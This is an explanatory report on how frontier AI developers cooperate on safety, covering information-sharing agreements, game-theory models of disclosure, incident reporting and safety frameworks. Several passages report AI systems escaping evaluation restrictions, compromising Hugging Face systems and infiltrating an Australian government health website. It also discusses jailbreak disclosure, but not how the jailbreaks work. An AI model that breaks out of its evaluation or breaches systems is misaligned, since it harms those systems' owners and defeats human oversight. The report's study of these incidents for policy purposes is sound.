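# How frontier AI developers cooperate on safety: from sharing information to joint research

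## The developers and five ways they cooperate

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but they also cooperate on safety. They warn each other about flaws and attackers, adopt common rules, test each other's models and sometimes do research together. Since September 2026, several of their leaders have also publicly called for the whole field to slow down.

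Only a few companies develop frontier models. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini through Google DeepMind. Those three, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, which many reports still call xAI) signed the voluntary White House safety accord described in WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Nvidia also signed, though it mainly sells the chips the others use for training. Microsoft trains models too, and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's non-profit for safety work. Less advanced developers include Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, two of the ten companies in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and a large number of companies, many of them Chinese, that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's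 *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight competitors trail the leading closed American models by just over four months. If that is right, any agreement among the American leaders leaves out competitors who will soon match the leaders' current models.

### Why safety is a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They define a collective action problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in their own interest to defect. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so a firm can cooperate and still compete as hard as it likes on everything else.

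A firm that develops AI carefully bears the cost of testing and of research into what its system might do, and it may have to postpone a release or abandon a project. If being first brings customers, data and talent, delay may cost the firm more than the testing. If a firm is careless, an accident can also hurt people who never bought its product. It can hurt competitors too, because it damages public trust in the whole industry. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, after which the nuclear industry set up and paid for a private body to evaluate its plants and circulate the results.

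AI had a smaller shock of this kind in July 2026, when OpenAI models bypassed the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. By the autumn, runaway agents worried governments, which deal with careful and careless developers alike. But Google, Anthropic and Meta confirmed containment failures of their own in September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), so nobody can say how much suspicion the OpenAI incident would have caused by itself.

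Competition makes the imbalance worse, as Askell and colleagues describe. When one developer trims its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives each rival a reason to trim as well. Once all have done so, their positions are roughly the same as before but their systems are riskier, and the process can continue until even winning is barely worthwhile. Drug companies also race to market, but regulation, liability and market pressure hold them to a minimum level of safety. Buyers of AI, by contrast, can hardly judge how safe a model is, and regulators may be little better placed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, refers to the same mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can worsen the risks.

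All this assumes that being first is a large advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Fladgate reports a different objection from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who holds that the laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. If so, each firm's interests match the industry's, and there is no coordination problem to solve. The narrow gap between competitors is some evidence against his view, since a firm gains more from cutting corners when a rival is close, but it is only indirect evidence of how any firm behaves.

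Whether cooperation between competitors is good depends on what they agree to do together. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem for the companies, but it benefits their customers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he believes many of the developers' safety concerns are sincere, but he also sees a conflict of interest because cheaper models threaten their revenue.

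### The five forms compared

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists sharing incidents, pooling computing power and building test models together as separate kinds of direct collaboration between laboratories. All of these fit within five broader forms. In information sharing, developers tell each other about warnings, flaws, threat data or findings, and each uses what it learns in its own work. In policy coordination, they adopt common rules, thresholds or standards, which each applies itself. In cross-testing, they run their own safety tests on each other's models. In joint safety research, two or more developers commit staff, models, data or money to one question. In joint restraint, they agree to slow, pause or withhold development or release together.

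| Form | What each party hands over | What a partner could misuse | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Descriptions of flaws, signs of an attacker at work, findings from its own tests. | A rival could exploit or publicise the flaw, or infer from a finding how far an unreleased model has come. | With difficulty, because a firm that withholds looks like a firm with nothing to report. Usually the same flaw has to surface elsewhere and someone has to compare dates. |
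| Policy coordination | Some of its freedom to set its own thresholds and safeguards. Few secrets change hands. | A partner could sign, apply the rule loosely and gain time on those who apply it strictly. It could also steer the rule towards whatever it does already. | Outsiders can compare published policies with published test results. What happens inside the firm is visible only to staff and auditors. |
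| Cross-testing | Access to its models, sometimes with safeguards relaxed. The tester reveals some of its methods in return. | The tester could train its own models on the answers, or keep a list of weaknesses for later use. | Access logs show unusual volumes or kinds of query. They do not show what the tester does with the answers afterwards. |
| Joint safety research | Staff time, unpublished ideas, and perhaps data, computing power or the inner workings of a model. | A partner could turn the results to making its models more capable, recruit the other side's researchers, or contribute little and take the findings. | Colleagues notice quickly when a partner does no work. They can rarely prove that it took an idea, since it can claim to have had the idea first. |
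| Joint restraint | Time, and with it revenue and any lead over competitors. | A partner could go on training in secret, or use the pause to catch up. | A forbidden release is public at once. A secret training run can stay hidden unless evaluators work inside the company, someone meters its computing power, or an employee talks. |

The table is ordered roughly by what a company puts at risk, from a single fact at the top to its position in the market at the bottom. The terms of a particular agreement can change that order. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes reported terms under which the two companies would access each other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface and keep none of the other's data. A company that accepts such terms shows its rival little more than it already shows paying customers, and it might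 well risk more by sharing a candid account of a security failure. Companies can also give up nothing by signing a common policy, if it only writes down what they all do already. Such a policy has no depth, which is how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what each would have done alone.

Developers do not have to adopt these forms of cooperation in order, and they have not done so. Researchers at Google and OpenAI published a safety paper together in 2016, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did so in 2017, years before the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. In September 2026, the heads of four leading laboratories endorsed a slowdown of the entire frontier, yet a far more modest plan, the cross-testing contract between OpenAI and Anthropic, seems to have failed that same month. Rai describes talks still in progress, but Ehsan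 (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contract stage.

One explanation is that it is easier to endorse restraint than to commit to it in a contract. Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. No pact obliged any competitor to wait too, so this was restraint by one firm rather than joint restraint.

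### Disclosing a flaw: two games

Game theory offers a compact way to say when a company will take such risks. Imagine two developers, A and B. Each has discovered a different way of phrasing requests that strips the safeguards from both companies' models. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to disclose what it has found. Disclosing counts as cooperating (C) and withholding as defecting (D). Seen from A's side there are four outcomes:

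- CC: both cooperate.
- CD: I cooperate, the other defects.
- DC: I defect, the other cooperates.
- DD: both defect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning is worth 3 to the company that receives it, because it can repair its model before an attacker strikes, and that the sender loses 1, because it spends staff time and reveals something about its own weaknesses. If both companies disclose, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

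| Prisoner's dilemma | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | CC: 2, 2 | CD: −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | DC: 3, −1 | DD: 0, 0 |

If B discloses, A gets 3 by withholding and 2 by disclosing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −1 by disclosing. A therefore does better by withholding whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by disclosing. A game with this ranking of payoffs, DC above CC above DD above CD, is a prisoner's dilemma.

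If both flaws instead come from a single weakness in how the two companies train their models, and engineers can find it only by comparing the two reports, each company gains a further 2 when both disclose.

| Assurance game | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | CC: 4, 4 | CD: −1, 3 |
| **A withholds** | DC: 3, −1 | DD: 0, 0 |

A still prefers to withhold if B withholds. But if B discloses, A now prefers to disclose, because that gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to cooperate. Mutual disclosure and mutual withholding are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

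Askell and colleagues put the choice in general form. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B cooperates. Then A should cooperate when

*p* × CC + (1 − *p*) × CD > *p* × DC + (1 − *p*) × DD

With the first table's numbers, this becomes 3*p* − 1 > 3*p*, which no value of *p* satisfies, so A would withhold even if it were certain that B would disclose. With the second table's numbers, it becomes 5*p* − 1 > 3*p*, so A should disclose if it thinks B is more likely than not to disclose. Reassuring A that B will probably disclose is therefore enough to make disclosure A's better choice in the second game, but not in the first.

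Five changes can favour cooperation, one for each term in the inequality. A may come to trust B more (*p*). Mutual cooperation may become more valuable (CC), or a company that cooperates alone may lose less (CD). The reward for exploiting a partner's openness may shrink (DC), or the result when both defect may become worse (DD). For example, a contract could add to the prisoner's dilemma above an expected penalty of 1.5 for a company that withholds from a partner that has disclosed. DC would then fall from 3 to 1.5, below CC, and the dilemma would become an assurance game in which A should disclose if *p* exceeds two thirds. The contract needs a larger penalty if withholding can go undetected. If it is detected one time in four, the penalty must be 6 to have the same effect, which is why the last column of the comparison of forms matters.

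The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game can both count as collective action problems. An older definition, from the philosopher Jon Elster, requires that each player be better off defecting whatever the others do, which is true only of the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues require only that each player be better off defecting given what they expect the others to do, so an assurance game among distrustful players also qualifies.

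The developers' public statements don't show whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's September call within hours, as a player in an assurance game would, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma also loses nothing by announcing good intentions. In November Amodei argued that only a legal mandate could make everyone comply. That fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it equally fits an assurance game with too many players for any of them to trust all the rest. The game probably differs from one form of cooperation to another. Cooperation on a flaw common to everyone's models resembles the assurance game in the second table, while a pause that one defector could use to take the lead looks more like the prisoner's dilemma in the first.

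Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the tables also leave things out. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, fall short without meaning to, or disagree about whether anyone broke the agreement. Each table also shows a single decision, which makes the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are for companies that deal with each other repeatedly.

### Chronology, 2016 to December 2026

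- June 2016: Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- June 2017: Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish a joint paper on training AI systems from human preferences.
- July 2019: OpenAI publishes its case for industry cooperation on safety.
- July 2023: Seven American companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and four of them found the Frontier Model Forum.
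- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at the Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires.
- 28 March 2025: The Forum announces its information-sharing agreement, by Felstead's dating.
- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests on each other's models.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for slower gains in capability, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind support the direction.
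- 15 September 2026: OpenAI says that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- 24 September 2026: Ehsan reports the end of the planned cross-testing contract between OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the voluntary accord at the White House.
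- By 12 November 2026: Ten AI companies and six governments back the "Paris call for AI safety and security"; BetaKit notes that Google and Meta have not signed.
- 30 November 2026: Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for limits or human control within hours of each other, as Ya Libnan records.
- 3 December 2026: The accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

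## Exchanging information about threats, flaws and incidents

The Frontier Model Forum is the main private channel between frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum's *Membership* lists Google where a later brief lists Google DeepMind, but the six companies are the same. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, also named these six, which do not include SpaceXAI or Nvidia, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026.

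The Frontier Model Forum is funded by its members' fees, and their representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission*. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. This test is generous, and the best new open-weight models would probably pass it if Mozilla's estimate of the gap is right. But the Forum also asks for a proven commitment to safety and security, and no Chinese developer is a member.

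In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information. Forum staff had spent about a year with the members' experts and lawyers working out its scope and its legal protections, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* recounts. They tried the idea first on material that members were publishing anyway. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get round a model's safeguards, and OpenAI had published reports on people who misuse its models. In both cases the Forum arranged for researchers at the other firms to receive notice. The agreement is voluntary, and only members take part. It covers three kinds of information:

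- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws: anything that compromises a model's safety, security or intended working. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in what a model learns from.
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on who is behind an attack, how they go about it, or technical traces that help others to spot them.
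- Capabilities of concern: things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting autonomously.

Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest of these to share, because they can reveal progress on an unreleased model. The agreement addresses this by limiting how recipients may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief of 12 May, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and safety research. Recipients may even use shared information to generate training data, if the data addresses a known safety gap. Such limits are hard to enforce, because a researcher who learns from a report that a rival's model has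 an unexpected skill will still know this when she returns to her ordinary work.

### From one developer's discovery to another's repair

A hypothetical case shows how much has to go right for one developer to warn another about a flaw. A tester at developer A finds a phrasing that makes A's newest model give dangerous help with biology. The same phrasing may well work on developer B's models, since both companies train on much the same public text. To find out, she would have to attack a competitor's product, which B's terms of use may forbid. If A treats the flaw as a bug in its own model and looks no further, the report may never reach B.

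Next, A has to decide how serious the flaw is. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, yet he finds in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that laboratories dispute the severity of what he reports, set their own timelines for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. Rival developers have at least as much reason to dispute severity. A common scale would help, and the Forum proposed one in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The scale grades a jailbreak by its scope, how much capability it gives an attacker and how easily an attacker can deploy it.

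Even if A rates its flaw as severe, it will still want to repair its own model before it tells anyone, because a report detailed enough to be useful also shows how to exploit the flaw. If the repair takes three weeks, B's customers can exploit the flaw for three weeks longer than if A had told B immediately.

The lawyers then read the report and decide whether the flaw fits one of the three categories, whether the examples give away trade secrets, and whether competition law lets A send them to a rival. Export control law can also apply, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on both competition and export control law. The lawyers will also worry that a written report might oblige A to notify a government. The Forum warns in its brief that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to such duties. A cautious lawyer may cut the examples, leaving B with a warning about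 a flaw it cannot reproduce.

A's report may never reach the right engineers at B. According to the Forum's brief, this can happen because recipients get too many reports of little value, or because no one at the receiving company is responsible for acting on them. If the report does reach the right engineers, they still have to build a filter against the phrasing, which will probably block some harmless requests as well. B may decide that fixing the flaw is not worth the complaints. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention no duty or deadline to fix a flaw.

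That makes six places where the report can stall: recognition, rating, A's own repair, legal clearance, delivery and B's repair. If a report has an 80 per cent chance of getting past each, it has a 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, chance of getting past all six. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a warning raised the recipient's payoff by 3 and lowered the sender's by 1. If only 26 per cent of warnings lead to a repair, the recipient gains 0.79 on average, which is less than the sender loses. Two companies that both disclose would each end up with −0.21, and would do better if both kept quiet. With a 90 per cent chance at each stage, the average gain rises to 1.59, and both companies are again better off if both disclose. These numbers are invented, and they assume that A's payoff falls by the full 1 even when its report doesn't lead to a repair. Still, they suggest that a routine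 improvement, such as faster legal clearance, can determine whether two companies have any reason to cooperate.

### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that can serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In its May brief, the Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the sharing with concrete safety improvements across the member firms.

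Outsiders can check very little of this. The Forum has not published the agreement, so they cannot tell whether a member may delay a report until after a product launch, or what happens to a member that uses a rival's finding to make its own models more capable. The Forum also does not say in either document how many reports there have been, or identify a flaw that one member fixed after a warning from another.

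The depth of the cooperation is also hard to judge. Researchers at competing laboratories often know each other and would probably have passed on some warnings without any agreement. It would help a great deal to know how many reports each member sent and received in a year, how long clearance took, and how many reports led to a fix. Publishing these figures would give attackers almost no useful information, and would also reveal any member that receives warnings but never sends them.

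In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. As of May, it still described this as future work.

### Sharing against model copying

Outsiders know most about one use of the channel, which the Forum has declined to discuss. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models. It is adversarial when someone does it to another company's model on a large scale and against the owner's terms of service.

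Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies wanted to detect copying more effectively, find out who was behind it and stop them. Even this exchange remained limited, because the companies were unsure what they could tell each other under antitrust guidance.

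Meserole argued to Congress that distillation threatens safety because a student model acquires its teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. If the student's developer releases it openly, anyone can misuse it with nothing to stop them. State-linked attackers could also use any capabilities a foreign developer gained by copying. The argument is serious if copied models come close to their teachers in cyberattack or biology. But at the time of Bloomberg's report, the three companies had not shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.

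The commercial case is easier to document. Most Chinese models are open-weight and cheap to run, while the American companies need paying customers to cover hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres and other infrastructure. One of Bloomberg's sources, citing estimates by US officials, said unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit. Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers together about powerful open-weight models, and noted that developers of closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

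Commercial interest would be enough to explain the sharing. If a copier distils B's model, A also faces the cheap competitor, so A gains directly by helping B defend itself. With an ordinary jailbreak report, most of the benefit goes to the rival that receives it. A copier that kept all the teacher's safeguards would test the commercial explanation. It would take just as many customers, but most of the safety argument against it would no longer apply. If the companies pursued it equally hard, revenue would be the better explanation for their behaviour. The episode shows that fierce competitors can run a working exchange when an outsider threatens them all, but it is much weaker evidence that they would warn each other of a flaw that hurts only one of them.

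### Sharing, reporting and response

After an incident, sharing information between companies is only one of the steps that may be needed. In its May brief, the Forum complains that people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, and distinguishes them as follows.

| | Timing | Direction | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuous, and usually before any harm | Both ways, or among many parties | Developers, researchers, governments and civil society |
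| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | One way, typically from a company to an authority | The company, and a regulator or oversight body |
| Incident response | In real time, as soon as someone identifies an incident | Depends on the incident | The developer's technical, legal and security teams, those affected, and outside experts or agencies if needed |

If one developer tells another about a jailbreak of its own model, that is information sharing. If a criminal uses the jailbreak and the developer has to notify a regulator, that is incident reporting. Blocking the criminal's account and fixing the model are incident response. The Frontier Model Forum stated in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, that it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

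The Forum wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that if every anomaly and near miss counts, regulators will get more reports than they can handle and companies will grow wary of mentioning early warning signs to anyone. It also asks for deadlines that give a company time to find out what happened before it must explain. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in a narrow definition, since they would have to do the reporting. The concern about too much reporting is still reasonable, but the Forum is assuming that companies do share their near misses voluntarily.

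### Warnings in 2026

In June 2026 a flaw became a public crisis between two Forum members, Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had obtained cyberattack information from Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

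Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) is the main source for what followed on Friday 12 June. An official said that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down Fable and a second model, Mythos, within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no further details of the threat. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that put both models under export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

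The controls lasted until 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique that Amazon had reported. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to the Miami Herald, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it before the controls ended. Anthropic accepted that the classifier would also block harmless coding requests more often. When it restored the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, some months before the Forum proposed its own.

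It is not publicly known whether Amazon warned Anthropic first, either directly or through the Forum. If it did and Anthropic judged the flaw minor, the report stalled over a disagreement about severity, much as Gleave describes. If it did not, Amazon bypassed a channel that Forum members had built for this kind of flaw. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon also had other ways to contact it. In either case, the warning reached the government, and Anthropic, which could repair the flaw, received an order to shut down. Once Anthropic had the details, it built the repair and got it through government testing in less than three weeks.

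The year's containment failures, including OpenAI's at Hugging Face and those at Anthropic, Google and Meta, also raise the question of whether a company will warn its rivals about its own failures. Developers run similar tests on similar models, so a company that hears of one escape can search its own records for signs of another. A private warning is most useful before the public learns of the incident.

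The public record does not seem to show whether any of the four gave such a warning. Outsiders could not see a message sent through the Forum's confidential channel, so the lack of a public report is weak evidence either way. But the agreement fits these incidents poorly, because its second category covers threats to AI models, and here the models were the attackers. None of the published categories simply covers an accident at a member's own laboratory, so a member would have to describe an escape as evidence of a dangerous capability or of a flaw in its safeguards.

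In another case, an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, including the portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate, and published the recommendations of a review on 10 November 2026, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). If disclosure was inadequate even to the government that owned the website, OpenAI's competitors probably did not hear about the incident much sooner, although nobody has shown this.

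That same day, ministers announced that they would legislate to make frontier developers operating in Australia notify the government of incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties" on those that failed to. The government has yet to define "incident", "rapidly" or "frontier AI company". The review recommended that it consider making developers report misaligned behaviour by their models as well as cyber incidents involving agents. This would go well beyond the data breaches that companies already report.

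A duty of this kind removes a company's choice to stay silent, which no voluntary agreement can do. It does not by itself warn other developers, because the company reports only to the authority. An authority that learns of an escape at one company would have to pass a usable account to the rest. In the Fable case, according to Anthropic, American officials did not give a usable account even to the company whose model they wanted to withdraw. Apart from the early-warning pledge in the Paris call, nothing public commits developers to telling each other about their own accidents.

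Penalties can also make companies more guarded. The Australian review therefore recommended that the government explore "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators may use a company's disclosures about an incident or flaw in later enforcement against it. A parliamentary committee had asked for something similar in October. The government accepted the review's recommendations, but its announcement of the new duties did not mention these protections.

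### What protects the reporter

The aviation industry found a solution after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misjudged how low they could safely fly and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

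Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew write to NASA about mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards and publish the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots and does not tell the FAA who filed a report. The FAA has bound itself not to use the reports for enforcement. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, so pilots have a selfish reason to report their mistakes. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

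Cybersecurity relies more on companies than on individuals to share information about threats. After a 1998 presidential directive, American industries began to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each for one sector, such as banking or electricity. A bank under attack can send technical traces of the attack to its centre, whose staff pass them on without naming the bank. A colour code shows how widely recipients may share the warning. A 2015 law added protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims for companies that share such traces in the ways it prescribes. Sharing is also easier because the traces reveal almost nothing about the bank's products, whereas a jailbreak report describes a weakness in the AI developer's own product.

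Developers lack most of this. The body that collects their reports answers to a board of their competitors, whereas pilots report to an agency with no stake in the airlines. Removing names does little to hide the sender in a group of six, because each recipient knows that the report came from one of the five other companies and can often guess which. Regulators have also not made developers a promise comparable to the one pilots have, and the Forum doesn't publish a collection of past cases that newcomers could learn from.

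The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for a sharing and analysis centre for AI, partly to deal with model copying. In June 2026, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead, because building on trusted relationships is quicker. He runs one of those channels, so he is not a neutral judge, but new institutions do take time to win trust. Unlike the Forum, a new centre could take reports from individuals, as NASA does. The Forum's agreement is between companies, so an engineer cannot use it to report an incident that their employer prefers to keep quiet.

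## Agreeing on common safety policies and on pace

A developer that gets a warning from a rival still decides alone how to respond. Policy coordination narrows that choice because developers settle in advance which capabilities require which safeguards. Frontier developers have coordinated this way since 2023 without a contract, mostly by copying each other's policies.

### How one company's framework became the norm

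Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, moved up a level, and Anthropic needed stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea and was urging other developers to adopt it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

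The companies' safety policies have different names but follow much the same steps. Each company picks a danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes how capable a model would have to be to make that danger much worse. It then tests new models for that capability. If a model has it, the company must protect the model better against theft and restrict what users can get from it.

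Anthropic's framework was easy to copy because the company had already done the drafting and taken the first criticism. Its leaders also wanted others to copy it, hoping to start a "race to the top". A company without a framework probably also found it awkward to explain to ministers and journalists why its competitor had one.

Publishing safety frameworks went from a habit to a norm at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to do so before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The sixteen included the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more companies signed later. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below them. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep it below the thresholds.

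In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks as of March 2025. Several signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had missed the deadline. That is still a fair result for a pledge with no penalty, though publishing a document is among the easiest things a company can promise. The pledge also let each company choose its own thresholds. Two developers can both have a rule about biological weapons but set very different thresholds, so similar frameworks don't show that the companies are equally strict.

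### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A safety framework binds only the company that adopts it, but any developer's models could be dangerous. If a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, a careful developer's restrictions lose it customers and protect the public much less than before. The frameworks address this with clauses that let a company relax its safeguards in response to what others do.

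Anthropic's clause has widened with each major revision. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing AI development towards disaster. The October 2024 version applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk openly and to press the US government to regulate.

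OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

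In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said more generally that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month had a similar effect. It reserved the highest risk rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could avoid that rating once a rival's model made the same catastrophe possible.

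A hypothetical example shows how these clauses interact. Suppose outsiders could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 8. An open-weight developer then releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. OpenAI's 2025 clause would let it drop to 3, provided this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. That condition would be easy to meet, because a second dangerous model adds little risk when one is already free to download. Anthropic could then cite two rivals with weaker safeguards and lower its own under its 2024 clause. The least careful developer with a capable model would in effect have set the level for all three, without OpenAI or Anthropic breaking its own policy.

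In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote its safety policy. It had previously pledged to stop developing any model it could not make safe enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a "significant lead" over competitors. The new policy also separated the safeguards Anthropic would adopt regardless of what others did from a stricter set it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research.

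The argument has force, but the condition will probably rarely apply, because developers seldom have a significant lead. The leading American developers have models of similar strength, and Mozilla estimates that even open-weight models are only a few months behind. If two developers were equally advanced and both adopted Anthropic's rule, neither would have to wait, however dangerous their next models were.

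These clauses are also a public offer of conditional cooperation, as in an assurance game. The company will keep strong safeguards if its rivals do. The offer works only if rivals can predict how the company will respond to them, and the clauses make this difficult. Each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable or its own lead is significant, usually without seeing inside the rival's laboratory. The clauses also describe how a company can weaken its safeguards in more detail than how it would restore them once a rival had improved. A body that applied one test to every developer could fix both problems.

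### The planned standards body

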